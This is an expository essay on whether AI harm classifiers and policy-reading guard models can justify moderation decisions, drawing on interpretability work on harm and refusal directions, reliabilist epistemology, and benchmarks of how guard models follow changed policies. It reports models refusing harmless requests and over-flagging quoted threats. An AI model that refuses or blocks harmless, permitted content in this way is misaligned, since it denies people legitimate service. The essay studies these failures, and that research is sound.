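If researchers have access to a model's internal workings, they can look for a representation of harm directly. A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and at each layer of the network every token has an activation, a long list of numbers. Researchers collect texts with and without some feature, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

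*v* = *μ*(with the feature) − *μ*(without the feature)

The result *v* is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers can check whether new texts with the feature produce activations further along this direction. They can then "steer" the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it runs, and see whether its output changes. The second step is important because a model may contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

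In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this method on 14 language models. They relied on a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they built directions from about 200 short scenarios, with breaches of social convention as one comparison. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

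The directions were built from written scenarios, but they also separated the labelled ordinary posts for all five concerns, even in models trained only to predict text. This is some evidence against a narrow shortcut. But the separation was sometimes small. Yu and colleagues report only that every ROC AUC was above 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, and they took each figure from the layer with the greatest separation.

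Steering gave clearer results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, adding the direction for that concern to the model's activations steadily shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected. Yu and colleagues also broke these activations down into narrower features. In one model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with ten such features had at least as much effect as steering with the whole direction.

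So these models have internal representations that influence their answers about moral concerns. The study does not show that a model uses them when it decides whether a post is harmful. Steering also changed the models' answers about political ideology. The theory predicts this, but it means that the directions affect more than moral judgement. An auditor testing a guard model would have to check whether its harm verdicts change with the direction for care. If its verdicts on sexual text changed mainly with the direction for sanctity, for example, it might be flagging text that people find impure rather than text that hurts someone.

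Zhao and colleagues studied harm more directly, in three chat models from 2023 and 2024. They wanted to know whether a model represents a request as harmful or merely produces a refusal. The two are hard to separate because chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the researchers looked at harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

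The researchers examined activations at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the fixed text that follows every request and leads into the answer. At the first point, the exceptions mostly resembled other requests of the same harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded. At the second, they resembled other requests that had received the same response. For example, a harmless request that the model refused was close to other harmless requests at first, but close to other refused requests a few tokens later.

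The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, where alarming words are common. If the model's representation of harm had recorded only such words as a proxy for harm, these requests should have resembled the harmful ones. They did not, so the alarming words seem to have affected the refusal more than the representation of harm. An auditor who looked only at refusals could therefore underestimate how well the model internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

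To test whether the two representations have different effects, Zhao and colleagues reversed the usual connection between harm and refusal. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No", which resembles a refusal, if it could not. With harmless requests, steering along the harm direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful requests, steering away from harm changed the answer to "No", but steering away from refusal did not. If the two directions were the same, steering along either one should have had the same effect.

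The researchers also used the harm representation as a classifier, with averages calculated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, and did better than Llama Guard 3 on all three models. It identified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2.

The method cannot establish that this direction represents harmfulness. The direction separates two sets of requests that people had already labelled or collected as harmful and harmless. The harmful ones may share other features, such as a criminal topic, that the harmless ones lack, in which case the direction may combine harm with a good proxy for it. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work in which the internal features for harm often corresponded to dangerous trigger words. Their own results make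 it unlikely that the direction tracks a simple list of words, but they do not rule out subtler proxies.

An auditor could run a more specific test for the woman's post by writing hundreds of pairs that differ only in who makes the threat, as the first two versions of her post do, and using them to calculate a direction in the classifier's activations. The auditor would then check the direction on new threats with different wording. If removing it made the classifier treat victims and aggressors alike but left its other verdicts unchanged, that would be good evidence that the classifier normally uses this distinction. The auditor would need access to the activations, which a platform can give but an outsider usually cannot get. Someone would also still have to decide that posts by the person making the threat are the ones that should come down.

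## Is it enough that the system is reliable?

We can measure how often a classifier is right even if we cannot see inside it. Reliabilists think this may be all we need to believe its verdicts.

Two birdwatchers, an expert and a novice, see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch. Both correctly believe that it is one, but the novice is guessing. The expert compares what she sees with her memory of many species, although she couldn't describe how she does it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) applies this example, which comes from the philosopher Richard Feldman, to machine learning. According to reliabilism, only the expert's belief is justified, because her method usually leads to true beliefs and guessing does not.

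The expert doesn't have to prove that her method is reliable. People's eyesight justified their beliefs long before anyone understood how eyes work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), one attraction of the theory is that it explains justification by how often a process leads to truth, which we can understand without relying on the idea of justification. But reliability depends on the surroundings. Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies find water by its polarised light. Oil polarises light even more, so they also land in pools of oil and get stuck.

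If reliabilism is correct, a moderator can be justified in believing a classifier's verdict even if nobody can explain it. The theory applies to the moderator's belief, so it doesn't matter whether the classifier believes anything.

### Reasons to trust an opaque algorithm

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops this idea into computational reliabilism. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm, for him, is one that would give true outputs most of the time over a suitable range of cases, not just one that has done so in the past.

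Nobody can observe such a tendency directly, so Durán looks for "reliability indicators". Some are technical, such as low error rates, tests on independent data and a history of success with similar methods. Others concern the science behind the algorithm, such as whether experts helped build it and whether it uses established concepts and theories. The rest are social, for example whether other researchers can replicate the results and whether they accept them after debate. No single indicator is enough, and how much each one matters depends on the context.

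Durán's main example shows why he doesn't rely on accuracy alone. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal, and it achieved a ROC AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not seem to come from memorising the photographs. Durán still denies that this network's classification could justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. What counts as criminal depends on laws, social conditions and disputed interpretations, and the network had no connection with research on any of them.

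A harm classifier is in a similar position if its only support is a high score against labels. The comparison is inexact because a threat is relevant to whether a post is harmful, whereas the curve of someone's mouth is irrelevant to whether he has committed a crime. Durán's verdict also depends on what the output means. If "criminal" meant only "has a conviction or is wanted by the police", the network might be reliable for people like those in the photographs. We therefore have to say what would make an algorithm's outputs true before we can call it reliable.

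In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that computational reliabilism pays too little attention to the person who reads the output. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may be certain that there is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. They also point out that computational reliabilism asks people to give reasons for thinking that a system is reliable, which Feldman's birdwatcher did not have to do. Most users can't assess those reasons, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it.

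The certifiers would need a list of the main design choices and the problems the developers expect, so some transparency is still necessary. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), another reliabilist account, instead calls transparency redundant, arguing that people can manage the risks of an opaque system without making it transparent.

### Must people be able to contest the verdict?

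Smart and colleagues accept much of the case for reliabilism but argue that it leaves something out. Companies and public bodies use models that nobody can fully explain. Smart and colleagues infer that these users accept the outputs because the models are usually right, which makes them reliabilists even if they don't know the theory. If a model is reliable, its users can be justified in believing its outputs without an explanation of them.

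But some outputs affect what happens to a person, such as a risk score that helps keep a prisoner in jail. Smart and colleagues argue that such decisions also need moral justification, which requires that the person can contest the decision and someone is accountable for it. The prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and a re-arrest rate among 10,000 prisoners does not show why he in particular would offend again. Smart and colleagues conclude that reliability alone cannot morally justify such a decision, and propose a "wrapper" of human processes around the model through which people can challenge its outputs.

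People who use opaque models are probably not all reliabilists. A platform may use a classifier just because it is cheap. Someone who trusts it because of its test results might instead be an evidentialist, who thinks that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence. Vandenburgh (2023) notes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that evidentialists can also accept a model's outputs. This doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because for both reliabilists and evidentialists the support comes from the model's general record and not from anything about the prisoner or the post.

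The claim that reliability justifies belief needs two qualifications. First, a model may be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Second, labels can be wrong, so a good test result supports the belief that annotators would call a post harmful more strongly than the belief that the post is harmful.

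Smart and colleagues base the requirements of contestability and accountability on the practices of law, medicine and banking. The requirements are plausible for institutions with power over people, but a single decision can be right without them. Suppose a moderator deletes a message that reveals where a woman is hiding from her ex. The deletion is right even if the platform has no appeals process. But without one, people whose posts it removes by mistake have no way to get the mistake corrected. So contestability seems to matter more for justifying the platform's general practice than for justifying each removal.

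The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reliabilism leaves no room for defeating or contesting a verdict. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that in computational reliabilism, a reliable process gives people only "defeasible reasons", which new information can overturn. Suppose the woman who quoted her ex's death threat shows that the classifier is often wrong about quoted threats. She has given the platform a defeater, a fact that removes its reason for believing this verdict, even though the classifier is right about most other posts. Smart and colleagues are correct that she can't argue with the classifier, although a policy-reading model could take her explanation into account, and might also accept a false one. They also say that people remain responsible when a model fails, so using a reliable model doesn't rule out accountability.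 The argument therefore shows only that reliability doesn't provide contestability or accountability by itself, but this is enough to support their proposal.

Whether human processes would provide them depends on what the reviewers do. A reviewer who sees only the score, and knows that the classifier is right 95% of the time, has good reason to agree with it, so the appeal would add nothing. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) cites research on cases where people who were supposed to oversee an AI system rubber-stamped its outputs. A useful reviewer would have to read the post, listen to the woman and have the power to reverse the decision.

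Even then, the reviewer might make more mistakes than the classifier. Suppose the classifier was right about 90 of 100 appealed removals, but the reviewer is right about only 85 of them. Anyone who cares only about correct outcomes would abolish the appeals. Smart and colleagues could answer that the reviewer gives each person a hearing, which has moral value even when it makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

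### Which success rate applies to this post?

Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of all posts but only 60% of posts that quote a threat in order to report it. If 200 out of 10,000 posts are of this kind, it is right about 120 of them and 9,380 of the other 9,800. If a moderator believes its verdict on the woman's post, we could call the process that led to the moderator's belief 95% or 60% reliable, depending on how broadly we describe it. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

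Describing the process as narrowly as possible doesn't solve the problem. For posts exactly like this one, the classifier is either always right or always wrong, so every true belief would be justified and every false belief unjustified. Buijsman discusses someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This method nearly always fails, but it gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it would count as perfectly reliable under a narrow enough description.

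Buijsman keeps the broad description, "believing what the system says", because a user who sees only the output does the same thing every time. Instead, he restricts the cases used to measure reliability to those with inputs similar to the actual one, where the system gave a similar answer or should have. For example, he describes software that classified people's gender from photographs. It was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group on which it did worst, so a user could be justified in believing its answer about a white man but not about someone in that group.

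We can apply this to the woman's post using the 200 posts that report a threat, all of them harmless, and 100 similar-looking posts that make one. The classifier flags 80 of the reports and 95 of the threats. Buijsman's range includes every post that it flagged or should have flagged, which is these 175 plus the 5 threats it missed. It was right about 95 of these 180 posts, or 53%. So the classifier's flag gives the moderator little reason to believe that the woman's post is harmful, even though the classifier is right about 95% of posts overall.

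This result depends on which posts count as similar. "My ex sent me this" and "I sent my ex this" use almost the same words, but different people are in danger. Vandenburgh describes a similar problem with X-rays. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the pixels no longer line up, so a mathematical comparison may rate the two images as very different even though the situation has hardly changed. A developer already needs a view about what makes a post harmful to decide which posts are alike for judging harm. The 60% figure is also hard to use in practice. A moderator has to read and understand a post to know that it quotes a threat in order to report it, and by then she hardly needs the classifier.

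Even if everyone agreed on the rate, they could still disagree about whether it was high enough. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. In a well-known example they use, a man believes his bank will be open on Saturday. He may know this well enough if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but he should check if a mistake would be disastrous. Some philosophers deny that the stakes affect whether a belief is justified, but they can still accept that the stakes affect how much evidence we need before acting. A platform might reasonably demand more evidence before deleting the woman's request for help than before putting a warning over it.

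### Mistakes that no person would make

Two systems with the same error rate can make very different errors. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) describes an imagined case in which an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system is right in 990. The oncologist and the AI disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only the error rates mattered, the AI's answer would be better justified.

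Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject this conclusion, drawing on a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but he occasionally calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that even a rare mistake of this kind would make us doubt whether Roger's other beliefs about cubes were justified.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if it would seem radically wrong to anyone who knew the right answer. They doubt that yes-or-no judgements can be radically wrong, which would mean that classifiers that only distinguish harmful from harmless posts can't make strange errors. But how absurd a verdict is depends on the post as well as on the number of possible answers. Most people would find it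 much stranger for a classifier to flag a soup recipe as harmful because of an extra space than to flag the woman's post.

If a classifier is wrong about one post in 100, a randomly chosen verdict has a 1% chance of being wrong, however strange its errors are. But strange errors can be harder to predict. A moderator can often guess which posts will confuse a tired colleague, but she may have no idea which will confuse the classifier, so she doesn't know which verdicts to check. A strange error also suggests that the classifier relies on something unrelated to harm. If so, its error rate may rise when people start to write differently.

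*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism is adequate for rigorous science only if it considers the nature and source of errors. Researchers need to know enough about the subject and about when errors happen to filter them out, but they don't need to understand the system fully. Anyone who read the soup recipe could catch the error at once, but nobody reads it if removal is automatic.

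Humphreys suggests accepting a model only if its errors never exceed a certain degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no amount of testing can prove that a model meets this condition, and that the rule might exclude an accurate model in favour of one that makes more, but less strange, mistakes. Vandenburgh replies that people make strange errors too. A driver may mistake a papier-mâché façade for a barn, which is a strange error given what the two are made of. In his view, what matters is how likely such errors are in actual use. This is a good reply for a system whose inputs are controlled, but on social media people have a motive to search for posts that fool the classifier.

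### Should a reliable system also be robust?

Vandenburgh also argues that reliability is not enough for trust. In his main example, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients with the disease come from one collection, and those of patients without it come from another. The collections also differ in how much space there is above the patients' shoulders, and the model partly relies on that space. It may be right about most patients, but its success depends on how they were standing. Vandenburgh compares this to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, which gives a true and perhaps justified belief, but not knowledge.

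He excludes this kind of luck with the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been wrong. This means the belief must also be true in similar situations where she would still hold it. A classifier that removes every post containing "kill you" fails this test even when it removes a real threat, because it would also have removed a post in which a victim quoted the words. Someone who believes the correct verdict only because the classifier gave it therefore doesn't know that the post is harmful.

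Safety doesn't require that the model use only relevant features. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and has to report *x*. It calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. When both numbers are 1, *z* is 1.3, and an accurate explanation would mention that *y* contributed 0.3. But the answer is always correct, because *z* is 0 whenever *x* is 0 and at least 1 whenever *x* is 1. A harm classifier could likewise give some weight to the words "kill you" and still be safe, provided that its verdict would be correct without them.

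Reliabilists can answer that relying on the wrong feature matters only if it makes the system less accurate in use. Vandenburgh replies that we need knowledge, not just a high success rate, before we stop investigating and act. He cites a legal example in which one company runs 80% of a city's buses. If an unidentified bus causes a crash, that company was probably responsible, but it seems wrong to hold it liable without further evidence.

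The comparison is convincing when a platform punishes someone, for example by closing their account, but less convincing for temporary measures. A platform with only minutes to decide whether to hide a probable bomb threat can't wait until it knows the threat is real. Human moderators who spend a few seconds on each post often won't have knowledge in Vandenburgh's sense either.

### Who checks the judgements of harm?

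We can call a classifier reliable only if we know when it is right. Birdwatchers who disagree about a flycatcher can catch it and test its DNA. When people disagree about whether a post is harmful, the developer can ask more people, but their answers are also human judgements. Durán calls it circular to justify a network's output by appealing to the internal functions that produced it. Testing a classifier against judgements like those it learned from may be circular in a similar way, at least when the labels are meant to measure harm rather than report opinions or apply a rule.

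Perception faces a similar difficulty, because nobody can test human eyesight without eventually looking at something or relying on another sense. One answer is that eyesight can justify beliefs without anyone first proving that it is reliable. Smart and colleagues say the same about machine learning. On this view, a classifier's verdicts *could* justify our beliefs, but that doesn't help a platform find out whether its classifier is reliable.

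Perception can show us our mistakes, which is more helpful. In an example from Smart and colleagues, someone sees that a door is closed and finds it closed when she reaches it. She still relies on her senses, but if she had been wrong, she could have walked through. Durán makes a similar point about microscopes. We trust them because people built them according to the laws of optics, because researchers already know something about what they are observing, and because other scientists can reject an observation. Each of these checks depends on human observers, but one check can reveal a mistake in another. We can check experts in a similar way, since most people can't follow an engineer's calculations but can see whether her bridges stay up.

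Some of these checks also work for harm. If the woman's ex is in prison, a moderator who thought her post put her in danger can find out he was wrong. People can also correct each other's judgements by giving reasons. Annotators who learned in discussion that the woman was the target would change their minds because of a fact about the post, not because others had outvoted them. Agreement is better evidence if people judged separately and have different experiences, because five annotators who learned from the same guideline may all make the same mistake.

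Beliefs about what counts as harm, and how serious it is, are much harder to check. A dragonfly that mistakes oil for water gets stuck, but later events may never expose a community's mistake about harm. Suppose nearly everyone in a community thinks that a woman's fear of her ex is trivial. They could label thousands of posts accordingly, train a classifier on the labels and find that it agrees almost perfectly with new annotators from the same community. The women who were afraid could tell them they were mistaken, but this would count against the classifier only if the people testing it took the women's judgement as evidence.

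## Is applying a written policy a way of judging for reasons?

Suppose the platform decides that the women who were afraid were right. If it uses a policy-reading model, it can add a sentence to its guideline: *Do not remove a threat that its target shares in order to ask for help.* This gives a reason to leave the woman's post up, so a model that applied it would seem to be judging for that reason rather than copying somebody's verdict. But a model can be given a policy and still judge by habits it acquired in training. Researchers can check for this by changing the policy and seeing whether the verdicts change with it.

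### How a policy-reading model works

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard could be given the platform's original guideline and the woman's post. Before its verdict, the model might write that the post contains a death threat from her ex, and that a request for advice is not clearly condemnation. The platform's staff could read this and see where the guideline needs another sentence, although the written reasoning may not show what produced the verdict.

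A classifier can learn the exception for shared threats only if annotators applied it often enough to leave a pattern in their labels, whereas a model that reads the policy has the exception in its input even if no annotator ever applied it.

This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as self-harm, and sends only that content to the reasoning model. If a platform did the same with a classifier that reacted to "kill you", that classifier would still determine which threats the reasoning model read.

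OpenAI rewarded its internal tool for matching experts' verdicts. A model could earn this reward by learning to apply whatever policy it receives, or by learning how experts usually judge familiar kinds of content. The two approaches would give much the same verdicts until someone changed the policy.

### Giving a model instructions or examples

A platform could also guide a model with past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two methods on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. A quarter of the posts were random, and Bluesky had labelled another quarter as harmful. The rest were unlabelled posts that closely resembled the harmful ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement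 between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.81.

With instructions, the models received up to about 3,000 words of policy: definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from the company that supplies Bluesky's automatic labelling. With examples, the models received ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, plus ten safe posts.

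On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 with the policy and 0.42 with the examples, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. These figures are imprecise because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them, and finding one more would have raised its F1 by about 0.02. But Gemini 3.5's two scores were also within 0.01 of each other on the groups with many more harmful posts.

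Instructions therefore gave the best models no clear advantage in accuracy, but Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long per post with the examples as with instructions. Smaller models may gain more from instructions. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports that two small models moderated better with a detailed policy than with a few examples or bare definitions.

The models also did best when the examples were typical cases of each label, and they flagged too much when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the post under review. The second method could get the woman's post wrongly flagged, because the moderated posts most similar to hers might all be real threats. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that relies entirely on similar past cases and decides each new one by a vote among their labels. A platform changes its policy by editing the collection of cases.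 Staff can see which precedents decided a case, but a precedent that consists of a post and a label contains no reason for the label.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to justify their verdicts on the posts that Bluesky had moderated and to quote the policy. Both models had the complete policy of 177 rules, but Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of them and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Many of these rules may simply not have applied. The citations are more informative where the two models disagreed. In one type of case, Gemma 4 called a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 called it safe and cited the exceptions. Gemma 4 labelled a crude insult involving Christ "intolerance", focusing on Christians as the target, while Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude", focusing on the language. Two of the researchers, who also had the complete policy, judged which model had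 decided better, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

### Changing the rules

Matching scores on a fixed policy cannot show whether a model is following its text. The table shows how three invented models judge the woman's post under three invented policies.

| Policy | Correct verdict | Model that follows the text | Model that always protects victims | Model that reacts to violent words |
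|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove death threats, except those the target shares to ask for help | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Remove every post that contains a death threat, even if the target shares it | Remove | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| The first policy, with the exception moved to the beginning | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove |

A developer who tested only the first policy could not tell the model that follows the text from the one that always protects victims. If the developer tested only the second, the model that reacts to violent words would also get a perfect score.

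Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 items, and nearly every image was allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity in a medical setting, while a family policy forbids all nudity. They measured accuracy and also calculated a score that gives a model credit only if it judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that forbids it.

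| Model | Accuracy (%) | Right under both policies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, was right about half the time, but it almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. It seems to have judged the image and largely ignored the policy. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues trained for this task, did much better. This may be partly because of how the researchers made the labels. AI models described each image's features, and a program applied the rules to the descriptions. Balagopalan and colleagues found that labels derived from facts in this way can be harsher than people's own rulings. People who judged the images without seeing the labels matched them 88% to 90% of the time.

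Text moderation has produced similar results, with some complications. For *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models rules for four imaginary sites. The rules for shopping reviews forbade insults, while those for live chat about video games allowed most of them. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 on the reviews to 0.51 on the chat. Dong and colleagues suspect that models can flag offensive words even when the rules explicitly allow them. They may be right, but precision also falls when fewer posts break the rules, even if a model applies them equally well. The chat rules allowed general insults, which were by far the most common offence in the data.

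Deleting a rule gives a more direct test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a policy and removed only the rules they had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The rate was only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built, according to *DynaGuard* (2025), to enforce policies that users write. DynaGuard also lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers reordered the same rules. Qwen3-4B's 64% needs some caution because the model was poor at recognising violations even with the full policy, with an F1 of only 27%.

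A good judge should also ignore changes that make no difference to a policy's meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements on LLM judges that assess what AI agents have done. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as a more lenient policy should. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when the researchers asked again without rewording it. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive rewording moved the exceptions to the front, as in the third row of the invented table.

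In Weng and colleagues' results, real changes had several times the effect of meaningless ones. This suggests they are wrong to conclude that judges react to both with "comparable strength". Still, it would be hard to defend to the woman a 9% chance that her post comes down because of where an editor put the exception.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of these tests, gave models long policies and conversations with a chatbot, and asked for the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. At the first level, the models could judge every rule separately. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote the policies with invented concepts, so models had to learn what the terms meant from the policy itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels, respectively. The larger version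 of gpt-oss-safeguard did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

These percentages understate how well the models judge single rules. If a model is right about 96% of rules and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 rules in a typical first-level policy right 0.96¹⁶, or 52%, of the time. For the average second-level policy, which has about 29 rules, the figure is 0.96²⁹, or 31%. GPT-5.5's decline between these levels may therefore be due mainly to the number of rules. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy per rule fell from about 94% to 87%, so exceptions and conditions do seem to have made single rules harder for it to judge. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy arranged for it, its second-level score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

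Some of the mistakes would also matter in the woman's case. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. The first two annotators made a similar mistake when they saw a death threat and did not notice whose it was. When applying a policy's exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to fit and missed context that ruled the exception out. Even when a policy states the right distinction, the model still has to recognise it in the text.

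### Training on reasons

OpenAI tries to build the policy into its main reasoning models with a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model first answers requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI then trains the model on good examples of this reasoning, with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy. In a later stage, an LLM judge, which can see the policy, scores the model's answers. OpenAI says the method makes its reasoning models safer in several respects than its earlier models, but the earlier models also differed in other ways.

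Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude was mostly a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, and generally relies on Claude's judgement rather than strict rules. It illustrates the risk of strict rules with the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might also learn to put protecting itself above the person's needs. The constitution still absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, because Anthropic thinks predictability matters more in those cases.

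An explanation might help with cases that no rule mentions. If a model has learned that threats are forbidden because they frighten and endanger the people they target, it could work out without a special exception that the woman's post is different. A model that has seen only labelled threats might also work this out, but only if its examples include enough quoted threats.

There is some evidence that reasoning helps a model follow new rules. In the deletion test, for example, Qwen3-4B improved from 64% to 82% with reasoning. Dong and colleagues found a less consistent effect. Under changing rules, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. In both studies the models reasoned before they answered, which is different from learning from reasons during training.

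Examples can also teach a model to follow new rules if the rules vary along with the verdicts. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs in which the image stayed the same and only the policy changed. Part of the training used this loss:

loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(blocking policy) − *s*(permitting policy)])

Here *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" and *m* is the margin by which the two scores should differ. If a model gave the woman's post 0.84 under both the first and the second policy in the invented table, the difference would be zero and the loss would equal *m*. The model can reduce this loss only by responding to the policy, because everything else in the pair is identical. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly edits rules and recalculates the correct verdicts, because adding a new policy to the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt to it.

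PolicyShiftGuard-7B's paired score was 70.4% on policies it had not seen in training, compared with 73.8% on familiar types of policy. Its ordinary accuracy fell much more, from 86.3% to 69.9%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%. So well-chosen examples can teach a model to respond to rules, but it is still uncertain whether explanations do this better. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model on the same posts and verdicts, give reasons to only one, and test both on policies neither had seen.

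### Who decides what "credible" means?

Suppose the platform changes its rule to "Remove credible death threats." Someone has to decide whether the ex's message is credible. The platform could define a credible threat as one that a reasonable person would take seriously, but then someone has to decide what a reasonable person would make of "I know where you live" from a man who has never been violent. A rule against "gratuitous" violence raises the same problem. Each further definition contains words that someone also has to apply.

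Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and correctly continues the series up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. We could give him another rule to explain the first, but he could misunderstand that one too.

Saul Kripke developed a more radical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all her past answers fit both operations. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant "plus" all along, so that she should now answer 125 to 68 + 57 rather than 5. Her past answers don't settle it, and any instruction she gave herself could be read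 in an equally strange way. Similarly, if a platform has judged only written threats, its decisions fit both the ordinary meaning of "credible" and one on which a voice message is never credible.

Kripke's problem would arise even for a perfectly clear policy. The more practical problem is that "credible" has borderline cases on which competent people disagree, as the Bluesky researchers did. Such cases also affect training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many policy definitions don't provide a right answer that a program can check. The developers therefore also rewarded the model using detailed marking criteria and the verdicts of an LLM judge, so the model learned partly from how others, including another model, applied the policy.

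*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt cannot completely govern a model's behaviour. This is right, but written rules cannot completely govern human moderators or judges either. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to a car, but a judge may have to decide whether it applies to a bicycle or a toy car. Courts still apply the law when they have to use judgement, so a model that has to use judgement can still be applying a policy.

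Wittgenstein answered that following a rule is a practice people learn through training and correction. At some point they apply the rule without interpreting it further. On Kripke's reading, we say that someone follows a rule if her answers generally agree with those of her community. This weakens the objection that a model applying a written policy depends on human verdicts. If using "credible" with its usual meaning requires agreeing with other people about ordinary cases, a model that had learned nothing from how people use the word could not apply the policy.

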